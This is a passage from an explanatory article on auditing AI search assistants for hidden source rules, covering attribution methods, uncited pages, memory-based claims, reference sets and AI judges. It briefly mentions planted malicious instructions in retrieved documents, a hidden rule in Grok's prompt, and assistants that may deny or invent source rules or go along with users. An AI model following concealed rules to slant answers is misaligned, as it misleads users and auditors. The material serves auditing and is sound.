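Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they could retrieve pages for only 63.2% of citations, and many of the missing pages were on forums that block crawlers. This is a good argument for the rate of unsuitable sources, since forums often score badly, but a weaker one for the rate of distortion, since models may not misrepresent forums more often than other sites. A downloaded page can also differ from the text the model received. However, the automatic judge agreed well with human annotators on a sample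 of 200 cases for each measure, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the 30.6%.

Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, and models from the same company tended to cite similar types of sources. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that the search system matters more than the model in choosing sources. The study covered only ten models from five companies, so other differences, such as how each company trains its models, could also contribute.

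A source rule can even improve these scores. Page P, the toxicologist's warning about turf, is a personal blog, which counts as unsuitable for a medical question, so citing it would probably lower an assistant's score. A rule that removed all personal sites would suppress P and make the assistant look more careful.

Accurate citations don't show that the evidence is balanced, because every citation can pass a check even when a rule for selecting sources has hidden most of the opposing studies.

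### Removing one document at a time

To find out whether a document influenced an answer, a researcher can remove it and measure the change. The simplest method, leave-one-out, does not require the model to write a new answer. The researcher keeps the original answer, a, and calculates how likely the model would be to produce exactly that text with and without document d. If q is the question, S is the set of documents the model read and π is the model, the score is

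LOO(d) = log π(a | q, S) − log π(a | q, S without d)

A score of x means that removing the document makes the original answer eˣ times less likely. Suppose the turf answer draws on A, a general overview, and B, a safety study. If A scores 0.1, the answer is still about 90% as likely without it. If B scores 7, the answer is about 1,100 times less likely without it, so B matters more.

Now suppose that the model also reads B′, a copy of B on another site.

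| Documents removed | Cost | Effect on the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.1 times less likely |
| B, with B′ still there | about 0 | Almost none |
| B′, with B still there | about 0 | Almost none |
| B and B′ | 7 | About 1,100 times less likely |

Scored one at a time, the two copies appear to matter less than the overview, even though the answer depends heavily on what they say. Each score is correct, because the other copy supplies the same information, but it doesn't follow that removing both would have little effect.

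*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computing needed for leave-one-out. Scoring every sentence in a long context normally requires a separate calculation for each one, which can take far more computing than generating the answer did. AttriBoT reuses earlier calculations, discards unpromising paragraphs before testing individual sentences, and substitutes a smaller model from the same family. Together, these methods can make the process more than 300 times faster.

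A large score can still be misleading, because it depends on the answer's exact wording. If the answer borrows a distinctive phrase from B, removing B makes that phrase much less likely, but the model might still reach the same conclusion in other words. A researcher can reduce this problem by scoring only the sentence that states the conclusion.

Another option is to have the model answer again without one piece of information. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) samples several new answers this way and counts how many still match the original. This is closer to what a reader cares about, and it requires only the answers, not their probabilities. But as the paper notes, the test treats information as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

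That can happen to every document at once. With four studies in favour of turf and one against, the earlier formula gives a 92.7% probability that turf is safe. Removing any one of the favourable studies lowers this to 84.5%, and removing the opposing study raises it to 96.7%. If the model's output is only a "yes" or "no" on whether turf is probably safe, it stays "yes" whichever single study is removed, so no study appears to have any influence. Removing all four favourable studies would lower the probability to 30% and change the answer.

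### Random removals

ContextCite measures influence without testing every document separately. It divides the context into sentences and makes a few dozen or more random selections of them, giving each sentence a 50% chance of being kept. For each selection, it calculates how likely the model would be to give its original answer after reading only those sentences.

Next, it looks for a simple formula that predicts these results:

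log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in the context and 0 if it did not, the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This suits the problem because, in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, an answer usually depended on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random selections were enough to score 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

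Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini. It predicted the effect of removing sentences better than several alternatives, such as measuring the model's attention to each sentence. When someone had planted malicious instructions in a document, the method gave them the highest score of anything in the context more than 95% of the time. In principle, an assistant's operator could score each line of the system prompt in the same way, which might also reveal a rule like the one in Grok's prompt.

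Random selection also partly solves the problem of copies, because it sometimes removes both at once. Take B and B′ again, and ignore the penalty on large weights. When B is present, the answer loses nothing. When B is absent, B′ is absent too half of the time, and the answer then loses 7, so the average loss is 3.5. B therefore gets a score of 3.5, and so does B′. (This treats log-odds and log-probabilities as the same, which is nearly true for long answers.)

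The scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. With five copies, removing one matters only when the other four are also missing, which happens one time in 16, so each copy scores 7/16, or about 0.44. An alternative, the Shapley value, is calculated by adding the documents in every possible order and averaging the difference each one makes when added. In each order, only the first copy added makes a difference, so each of the five gets a fifth of the total, or 1.4. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares this approach with leave-one-out and warns that leave-one-out is less robust when a system has not filtered out duplicated sentences.

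*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of duplicated facts in long documents such as financial reports, where a chart and a paragraph may give the same figure. In the main sample, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact that also appeared somewhere the benchmark had not marked. For questions with such copies, the researchers covered up either the marked passage alone or every passage that stated the fact. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was covered but became wrong when every copy was covered.

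Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third of what it normally would, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage would. These scores roughly match the calculation above. Only 25 to 32 questions per model met the conditions for the covering test, so the percentages are imprecise, but the effect was large in all four models.

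These tests cannot determine which of several copies the model relied on, but they can help distinguish between kinds of source rule. Blocking one website might have little effect if another makes the same argument. A rule that removes pages because of their conclusion would remove all the copies, so testing pages one at a time would underestimate its effect.

### Claims drawn from memory

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected context attribution to reveal when a model was relying on its training, because no part of the context would then get credit for the claim. In November 2026, Abbas, Zia and Windridge tested this in *Cited but Unused*.

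Suppose the retrieved passages date a treaty to 1921. The researchers change the date to 1945 everywhere, including in the titles, and ask the model for the date again. A model that answers 1945 relied on the passages, and one that still answers 1921 relied on memory, because the passages no longer contain that date. The researchers ran this test with 800 questions on each of six open models.

The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally relied on memory more often, and the 14-billion-parameter version did so for 13.3% of claims. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A citation therefore doesn't indicate that the model got the claim from the page.

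The researchers then tested whether ten methods could distinguish the two kinds of claim. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method correctly ranks a random claim from memory against a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | AUROC | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.507 | One |
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 to 0.667 | Six |
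| Probabilities of the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.697 to 0.877 | Six |

ContextCite did no better than chance, although this result comes from a single model with only 35 claims from memory. Leave-one-out was only a little better. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage weakens the support for every answer, so it reveals little about where the chosen one came from. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same fact, removing one passage has little effect, whichever source the model used.

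The best methods compared the model's predictions for the exact word or number in dispute, with and without the passages. But they mostly detected what the model knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. Even at its most precise, the researchers' own detector was wrong about most of the claims it flagged as coming from memory.

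*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different benchmark. When the context overlapped with what the models had learned in training, all the attribution methods it tested were close to chance at telling the two apart.

Newer removal-based methods are better at finding the source sentence relevant to an answer. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes one sentence at a time and measures how the model's probabilities change for every possible next word, not only the words it chose. On average, this was about 10% more accurate than earlier methods, including ContextCite, at finding the sentence that human annotators had marked as relevant. But a method can find that sentence even when the model could have answered from memory, so the higher accuracy does not resolve that problem.

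Abbas and colleagues also checked whether citations supported the claims, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. This did not help, as the results were indistinguishable from chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in normal use, but it can't fully explain the result here, because the altered passages contradicted every claim from memory. The checker failed to detect the wrong numbers. A better checker might have caught them, but it still couldn't show whether the model had used an unaltered page, because that page would support the claim either way.

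The measured rate of reliance on memory also depends on how far the researchers move the dates. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was 8.5% when they moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved them by more than a century. Some claims labelled as memory may therefore come from a model that read the passage and found it implausible. In about a quarter of cases, which the researchers did not count as memory, the same model gave the altered date but objected that the source seemed wrong. Larger models may be better at detecting such changes. The test also covers only claims that contain a number, and nobody can run the full comparison on most commercial models because their developers do not release the necessary probabilities.

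These results make it harder for someone investigating a source rule to know what a citation proves. Suppose an assistant answers that turf is safe and links to four favourable studies. The answer may be based on those studies, or the model may have already been inclined to give it and cited them as support. In the second case, restoring the missing studies might not change the answer much, and the bias could come from the model's training instead of its search.

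### Pages read but not cited

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* tried to measure how much AI assistants read without giving credit. It examined about 14,000 answers that 11 models gave to real users in March and April 2025. For each answer, it calculated

attribution gap = relevant pages visited − pages cited

The researchers counted a page as visited if it appeared in the search log, and assumed that the provider had already removed irrelevant pages from it. They did not count citations missing from the log. If the turf assistant reads five pages and cites three, its gap is two.

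| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no pages visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-4o seems to have the best record, probably only because its logs are incomplete. About 7% of its own citations did not appear in them. A company could reduce its measured gap to zero by listing only the pages it cites. An assistant that never searches also has a gap of zero.

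More recently, in *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet services to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on several occasions in September and October 2026. They used OpenAI's developer interface, which returned the full list of pages from each search. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3, so the citations alone would have left out about 23.

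This does not show that OpenAI's models credited far fewer of their sources after 2025, because the models and questions were different and the newer list includes everything the search returned, relevant or not. It does suggest that a gap of zero in the earlier study is weak evidence of how much GPT-4o read. Companies are still difficult to compare because Google's interface lists the sources Gemini used but gives no ranked list of everything it found, and Chen and Koudas could not repeat the test with Perplexity.

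All 22,315 pages that GPT-5.4 nano cited came from its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Part of this gap was due to position alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the model eight sources in different orders, and it cited the same source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

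Among pages of the same rank, the model also cited some kinds more often than others. The odds of a citation were 1.7 times as high for companies' own pages as for other pages, but only about a third as high for product comparisons and Reddit threads. An answer's links can therefore make its research look more reliant on companies' claims about themselves than it was.

A large attribution gap is not necessarily a problem, because it counts all uncited pages equally and many of them may be redundant. An uncited page that strongly influenced the answer is more worrying. P could be such a page if a source rule allowed links only to partner publishers. Someone with access to the context and the model's probabilities could look for these pages by calculating leave-one-out scores for the uncited ones.

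Uncited pages also make it harder to tell which claims come from the model's memory. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the user had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Chen and Koudas attribute this to the model's memory. They have some evidence, because the model was much more likely to name brands that it also recommended without searching. But it had also read many pages that it did not cite, and some of these may have named the brand.

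### Documents that have no score

If a source rule removes P before the model reads anything, none of these checks can detect the loss. There is no citation of P to verify, and P does not appear in a log of the pages the model read. The leave-one-out formula gives exactly zero, because the set of documents without P is the same as the set the model had:

log π(a | q, S) − log π(a | q, S) = 0

ContextCite does not give P a score at all, since it can remove only text that was in the context.

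*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that store notes from past conversations and retrieve some of them to answer questions. Some of these systems test whether a note is worth keeping by deleting it and checking whether the answers get worse. If the system never retrieves the note, deleting it changes nothing, so the note seems worthless. On two benchmarks, this happened to 54% and 67% of the notes the system needed to answer correctly.

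They separate a note's effect into two parts, which apply equally well to a web page:

effect of being available = probability of being retrieved × effect once retrieved

Suppose reading P would lower the average stance of the turf answer by 0.6, on the scale from −1 to +1. If the search retrieves P half the time, making P available lowers the average by 0.3. If a source rule blocks P, the search never retrieves it and the effect is zero, however persuasive the page is. A score of zero can therefore mean either that reading the page has no effect on the average stance or that the search never retrieved it.

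To separate these possibilities, one has to put the document into the context. If Y is the stance of the answer, the effect of adding document d is

effect of adding d = E[Y | q, S with d] − E[Y | q, S]

where E stands for the average over many answers. In Behnam and Wang's version, the added item replaces the lowest-ranked one, so the context contains the same number of items in both cases. For P in the example above, the result would be −0.6. Before anyone can calculate it for a real answer, they have to find the missing document without relying on the assistant's own search.

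## Finding the evidence an answer left out

A parent with one answer about turf can do some rough checks for missing evidence in ten minutes, but an auditor who has to defend a finding needs to collect the evidence independently, which can take days.

### Checks on a single answer

The parent can start by opening the cited pages and following their references. If three of the four favourable pages rely on the same manufacturer's test, the answer rests on less evidence than it seemed to. The references may also name opposing studies that the assistant could have found. Even if the cited pages are all sound and independent, their quality doesn't show what is in the pages the answer left out.

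A source can also seem missing when the assistant just hasn't named it. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested four AI models on 140 Canadian news articles with web search turned on. About 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When they asked directly for the outlet's name, 74% to 97% of answers gave one. Asking where a claim came from is therefore a useful check before concluding that its source is absent.

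Next, the parent can look for the opposing claim with an ordinary search engine. Finding several credible warnings would show that the answer left something out, but not how much evidence supports each side, because searching for warnings favors warnings. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, opinions of nuclear energy were 1.39 standard deviations more favorable in the group given the positive phrase than in the group given the negative one.

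The researchers repeated this with answers from an early version of ChatGPT and found a difference of 0.50 standard deviations, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. So two opposite questions can get opposite answers without any source rule. A neutral query, such as "artificial turf children health evidence", is a fairer check on what the assistant missed.

The parent can also ask the assistant for the strongest evidence against its conclusion. If the assistant links to three good studies, it can evidently reach them, and the first answer more likely left them out because of a narrow query or a length limit than because of a ban. If it finds only weak objections, either the case against turf is weak or the search can't reach the better studies, and the parent can find out which only by looking elsewhere. Weak objections may also mislead the parent more than none at all, because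 they make it look as if the assistant has weighed both sides fairly.

Asking an assistant about a specific document works better than asking it what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that language models are much better at deciding whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. In one task, a model had to find the words in a short list that fitted a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.77 when judging words one at a time and 0.48 when listing them all. The gap almost closed when a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reasoned before answering. That improvement may not carry over to finding the strongest evidence against turf, because no explicit rule defines which evidence is strongest.

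A parent who has heard of P, the toxicologist's page, should therefore give the assistant its title and address and ask for a summary of the page's conclusions. An accurate summary with a link shows that the assistant can reach P, so ranking or the wording of the first question probably kept P out of the first answer. If the assistant can't open P, the site may be blocking the assistant's crawler or a filter may be excluding the site, and the parent can't tell which. A summary without a link could come from the model's training data, or the model could have made it up.

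Whatever the reply, the parent can paste P's text into a fresh conversation, with memory turned off, and ask the original question again. In the old conversation, the model's earlier answer could bias the new one toward the same conclusion. If the conclusion changes, P's absence may have mattered. But the change could also occur because a pasted document is more prominent than one search result among five, or because the model is going along with what the user seems to believe. If the conclusion stays the same, the model may have given P little weight, or another source may already have made P's argument. Asking the question a few times with P and a few times without it at least shows how much the answer varies by chance.

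An assistant's answer to whether it has a rule about sources is weak evidence either way. If a filter removes pages before the model reads anything, the model can deny that the filter exists because nothing in its input reveals it. A developer can also tell the model to keep its instructions private, as xAI did in the prompt that contained Grok's rule about Musk and Trump. Conversely, a model may invent a plausible rule because the question suggests that one exists. Grok's disclosure was convincing because it quoted a specific instruction and xAI then confirmed it. An instruction repeated word for word in several separate conversations is better evidence than a vague description. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants describe their own source rules correctly.

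### Building a reference set

An auditor needs a reference set, which is more systematic than these checks. It is the auditor's own list of the relevant evidence on a question, collected without using the assistant under test. The methods for building one come mainly from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every study on a question and report how they searched.

The question has to be narrow enough for two people to agree on which documents address it. "Is turf safe?" is too broad, because pages about knee injuries would count as well as pages about chemicals. "Does playing on turf with rubber filling expose children to harmful amounts of chemicals?" is better, and the auditor should ask the assistant that exact question.

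The auditor then writes down the criteria for including a document, such as its language, date, type of publisher and how directly it addresses the question. The set of documents should end somewhat before the date of the assistant's answer, because search indexes take time to add new pages. These criteria are also a source rule, so if they admit only journal articles, they exclude P, and the audit cannot find that the assistant suppressed it. Where a criterion is debatable, the auditor can build a strict set and a looser one and report results for both.

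*Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) advises searching several databases. On the web, the auditor also has to find out who supplies each search product's results, since two products that buy from the same company draw on the same index.

A poorly chosen query can miss relevant documents even when the index contains them. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* looked at nine medical reviews, whose searches of two large databases found 256 of the 302 studies that the reviews included. For one review, the searches missed 14 of 51 studies even though the databases contained all 14. An auditor should try several wordings and follow the references in the documents that turn up. Otherwise, the auditor won't notice when the assistant leaves out a document that the auditor's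 own query also missed.

To remove duplicates, the auditor first merges copies of the same document at different addresses, then notes which of the remaining documents report the same study. Both counts are useful because the assistant could have selected any of the documents, but the strength of the evidence depends on the independent studies behind them.

At least two people should then label each document's stance and quality without seeing the assistant's answer, because someone who already suspects the assistant might rate the pages it used more harshly. A language model can help with the labelling, but a person should check its labels when the evidence is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four models on claims with conflicting evidence. All four sometimes called such claims supported or refuted, even though they could answer "conflicting". They were also reluctant to call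 evidence insufficient. If a model treats single documents the same way, it will label some balanced pages as partisan.

Finally, the auditor freezes the set by saving a dated copy of every page and finalizing the labels before comparing the set with the answer. Otherwise, the auditor could too easily find a reason to drop an inconvenient document. The log should list each index, the exact queries, the dates and the number of results. *PRISMA-S* (2021), a reporting guideline for literature searches, is a useful model. It was written because published reviews often describe their searches poorly.

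### Estimating what the searches missed

The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many sources both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one index finds 40 relevant documents about turf and another finds 30, with 20 in both lists. The larger list contains 20 of the other list's 30 documents, or two-thirds. If the index behind it found two-thirds of all the relevant documents, its 40 imply a total of 60. In general,

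N = M × n / m

where M and n are the numbers found by each search, m is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total. The two lists contain 50 different documents (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are still missing.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, tried this on clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched Medline for trials published over almost 11 years and, separately, searched the journal by hand. They estimated a total of 160 trials (95% confidence interval 158 to 164), which implies that the two searches together had missed about two.

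For small samples, they recommend a slightly different formula:

N = (M + 1)(n + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This barely changes the turf estimate, which falls from 60 to 59.5. But the 95% interval, from the variance formula in the same paper, runs from about 50 to 70, so the auditor's two searches may have found everything or missed 20 documents.

The journal was an easy case because it had a fixed number of issues and someone could look through all of them. Nobody knew the true number of trials, so the result is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is accurate. The method's assumptions are harder to meet on the web.

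The estimate depends on the auditor recognising every document that appears in both lists. If the auditor fails to match two of the 20 shared documents because one list has a draft and the other has the published version, the overlap falls to 18 and the estimate rises to 67. The collection also has to stay the same between the searches, which is a good reason to run them on the same day.

The most important assumption is that the searches are independent, so that a document found by one is just as likely as any other document to be found by the second. Popular pages are easy for every search engine to find, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the indexes specialise in different things, such as journals and news, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

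The worst case for an auditor looking for hidden sources is a document that neither index contains. Such documents don't change any of the three numbers, so the formula gives 60 whether there are none or 500. P is one of these documents if its site blocks all search crawlers. The auditor can partly make up for this by searching in other ways, such as asking toxicologists which studies they consider important.

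Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, show that comparing two similar indexes can give a misleading estimate of how many relevant articles exist. After searching two databases for articles on the quality of trauma care, they had found 174 and estimated a total of 186, with a confidence interval of 180 to 194. A third database brought the number found to 186, matching the first estimate, but raised the estimated total to 236, well outside the earlier interval. For the smaller group of articles that met the stricter criteria for the final review, the estimate rose only from 42 to 43, and the researchers had found 40.

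Other reviews also had much larger gaps under looser criteria. In *The capture-mark-recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (2009), Kastner, Straus and colleagues estimated that there were 1,838 potentially relevant articles at the first screening, of which the review had 1,246. For articles that passed a full reading, they estimated 49, of which the review had 42. The estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models that estimated 82 and 127 missing articles from the same searches.

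An auditor can use these estimates to decide when to stop searching. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) offers an optimistic rule, which uses the central estimate of the total, and a conservative one, which uses the top of the confidence interval. With 50 documents found, the turf search is 83% complete under the optimistic rule and 71% complete under the conservative one. If the target were 80%, the conservative rule would require another search.

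### Comparing the answer with the reference set

Suppose 30 of the auditor's 50 documents favour turf and 20 oppose it. The assistant used eight of them, all favourable. If it had chosen eight documents at random, the probability of this would have been

C(30, 8) / C(50, 8) = 5,852,925 / 536,878,650 ≈ 1.1%

The ten or so documents that the searches missed could change this figure, but the result would still be unusual. The probability would be 3.0% if all ten favour turf and 0.2% if all ten oppose it.

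However, the comparison is reliable only if you have a full list of the pages the assistant read, since the assistant may have used some opposing documents without citing them.

The calculation also doesn't show a 99% chance of a source rule. It rules out a random draw, and no search engine draws at random. Suppose that 20 of the 50 documents are recent, directly relevant and from established publishers, and that 17 of these favour turf. An assistant that chose its eight from this group without regard to stance would choose only favourable ones 19% of the time. It would not have considered the other 30 documents, of which 13 are in favour and 17 against.

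The auditor therefore needs to compare similar documents. Before looking at which ones the assistant used, they can pair each opposing document with a favourable one of similar relevance, date and quality. Only the pairs from which the assistant used exactly one document are informative. If stance made no difference, the assistant would be equally likely to use either document in each of these pairs. It would then choose the favourable document in all of six pairs only 1.6% of the time. With three pairs, this would happen 12.5% of the time, which is too often to be strong evidence that stance mattered.

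Matching can also hide the effect the auditor is looking for. Suppose a source rule demotes personal websites, and most of the warnings about turf are on personal websites. If the auditor matches documents by publisher type, they compare personal sites only with other personal sites, and the effect disappears from the results. A comparison that ignores publisher type would reveal the one-sided effect, but couldn't show whether the developer intended it or just wanted reliable sources. It is best to report both comparisons.

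A careful match on one question can still be a coincidence. An auditor who checks 100 questions should expect about one result at the 1% level by chance. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that covert political bias is detectable only across many answers, because each answer can be defensible by itself.

### Whether the omission matters

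Many of the documents an answer leaves out would have made no difference to it. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) criticises the usual measure of a search, the percentage of relevant documents found, for giving a tiny study the same weight as a large, careful one. Conclusions can be clear before a search has found everything. An omission is material if the missing document would have meaningfully changed the answer. The auditor can test this by adding the document and repeating the question.

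This works best with search turned off. Otherwise the model might fetch different pages each time, and the auditor couldn't tell whether those pages or P had changed the answer. The auditor gives the same model the question and the text of the eight documents it used, through the developer interface if there is one. This reconstruction won't include the assistant's hidden instructions, so the auditor should first check that its conclusions roughly match the live assistant's.

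The auditor then replaces the lowest-ranked of the eight documents with P and asks again. As a control, they also run a version in which another favourable document of similar length and quality takes that place, since any change to the context can alter an answer. Each version needs many runs, with the documents in varying order because some models favour the first ones. The results of 20 runs each might look like this:

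| Documents in the context | "Safe" | "Unclear" | "Unsafe" | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 18 | 2 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Control document swapped in | 16 | 4 | 0 | +0.8 |
| P swapped in | 6 | 10 | 4 | +0.1 |

P lowers the stance score by 0.7 compared with the control. With 20 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for this change is roughly −1.1 to −0.3, so omitting P materially changed the answer. The auditor would have needed far more runs to distinguish a difference of only 0.1 from chance.

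Restoring one missing document may not visibly change the answer, even when restoring several would. In the earlier calculation with ten studies, restoring one of the five hidden studies would leave the answer at "yes", but restoring four would reverse it. The auditor should therefore also restore missing documents as a group. The group should be chosen in advance, because trying different groups until the answer changes would prove very little.

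An answer can gain a caution or become less confident without changing its main conclusion, and these changes are worth labelling too. For example, if P includes a warning that toddlers may swallow the rubber filling, adding P might leave the verdict at "safe" but add a caution that a parent of a toddler would want to know.

A material omission still isn't necessarily suppression, since an ordinary length limit can exclude an important document.

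### Recording the judgements

An auditor who makes hundreds of these judgements needs a consistent way to record them, including the ones the evidence doesn't settle. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record for a related problem, in which an answer relies on a source without disclosing that source's connection to the subject. In its example, an answer recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. The review may fully support the sentence that cites it, but readers would probably trust the recommendation less if they knew about the payment.

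The record contains four judgements, each marked 1 for yes, 0 for no, or U for unresolved. They are whether a relevant relationship exists (I), whether the answer adopts the source's claim (A), whether the relationship is material to how a reader should interpret the claim (M), and whether the answer adequately discloses it (D). If all four are known, the result is

R = I × A × M × (1 − D)

A record counts as an omission only if the relationship exists, the answer adopts the claim, the relationship matters and the answer doesn't disclose it. If any of these four judgements is U, the record is unresolved. Of the 81 combinations, one is an omission, 15 are not, and 65 are unresolved.

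This rule is stricter than logically necessary. If there is no relationship, R must be zero even if nobody has checked the disclosure. A looser rule that accepted such cases would resolve 66 combinations instead of 16. Zhou and colleagues accept resolving fewer combinations so that every resolved record is fully documented and missing evidence never counts as a clean result.

An auditor could adapt the record for missing documents by changing what each judgement refers to.

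| Judgement | Undisclosed relationship | Missing page P |
|---|---|---|
| I | Is the source connected to the subject? | Does P meet the inclusion criteria? |
| A | Does the answer adopt the source's claim? | Did the assistant leave P unused? |
| M | Does the connection affect how to read the claim? | Does adding P change the answer? |
| D | Does the answer disclose the connection? | Does the answer disclose the gap? |

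If the provider reveals only its citations, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant left P unused or read it without linking to it. A is then U, and the record stays unresolved even if P is clearly relevant and material.

In the original design, every resolved judgement points to a passage in a saved copy of the source or the answer. New evidence creates a new version of the record instead of overwriting the old one. A suspicious tone or a surprising rank is a reason to investigate but isn't enough to resolve a judgement.

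So far, Zhou and colleagues have tested the format only on synthetic records. Their program gave the intended result for all 81 combinations and rejected all 192 deliberately corrupted records. These results show that the program follows its own rule, but not that two people would agree on whether something is material, which is probably the hardest of the four judgements.

### What AI judges miss

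Comparing every answer with 50 documents is slow, so auditors will want a language model to do it. But models are much better at detecting errors in a text than at detecting omissions.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested each scored at least 86.2%. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle with omissions because their attention mechanism has nothing to attach to where text is absent. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores considerably, but an auditor can do that only if they already know where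 the gaps are.

Those models are out of date, but the problem has persisted. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing an answer key detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can challenge a listed item but can notice a missing one only by thinking of it independently.

The most detailed test concerns medical notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then tested whether AI judges, which also had the transcript, scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. The eight types of judge succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Telling the judge to look for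 omissions or asking it eight times helped a little, but not enough to make the judge useful for checking one note at a time.

Splitting the task into steps worked better. In one version, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then a judge checks whether the note contains each one. This flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, and let it reason at length, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned a removed fact elsewhere. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, although the company's own judge was among those that did badly.

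A reference set supplies the list needed to use this approach on search answers. The auditor can ask whether an answer reflects the argument of P, then of the next document, and so on, instead of asking what it left out. But the list has to contain only documents that matter. One method in the medical test checked each note against about 62 unfiltered facts, and it wrongly flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Similarly, a judge that objected whenever any of 50 turf documents was missing would object to every answer.

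Judging research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, seems to be harder still. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in agents' work and tested whether AI judges scored the original higher. One type of flaw was leaving out relevant evidence that the agent had already collected. Across all types of flaw, the best judges scored the original higher in 45.7% of cases for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the final report. These rates are poor, although they can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a random pick, because ties counted as failures. Judging one section at a time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on reports from 32.5% to 56.9%.

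A judge's verdict is much more informative when it flags an answer than when it passes one. Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers have a material omission, and a judge performs as well on them as the step-by-step method did on medical notes. A flagged answer then has an 80% chance of containing an omission, while an answer that passes still has a 25% chance, only slightly below the original 30%. These estimates may be optimistic, because the settings that worked on the constructed notes did not carry over to notes from real products.

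## Testing for a pattern across many questions

Suppose Company B, a maker of artificial turf, advertises with an AI assistant's owner, and the assistant leaves a critical study of B out of an answer. One such omission could easily be a coincidence. Coincidence would be a less plausible explanation if the assistant repeatedly left out criticism of B on questions where it included similar criticism of a rival, Company A. A paired audit looks for such a pattern by asking matched questions that differ in one respect and comparing the sources and conclusions in the answers.

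### Designing the pairs

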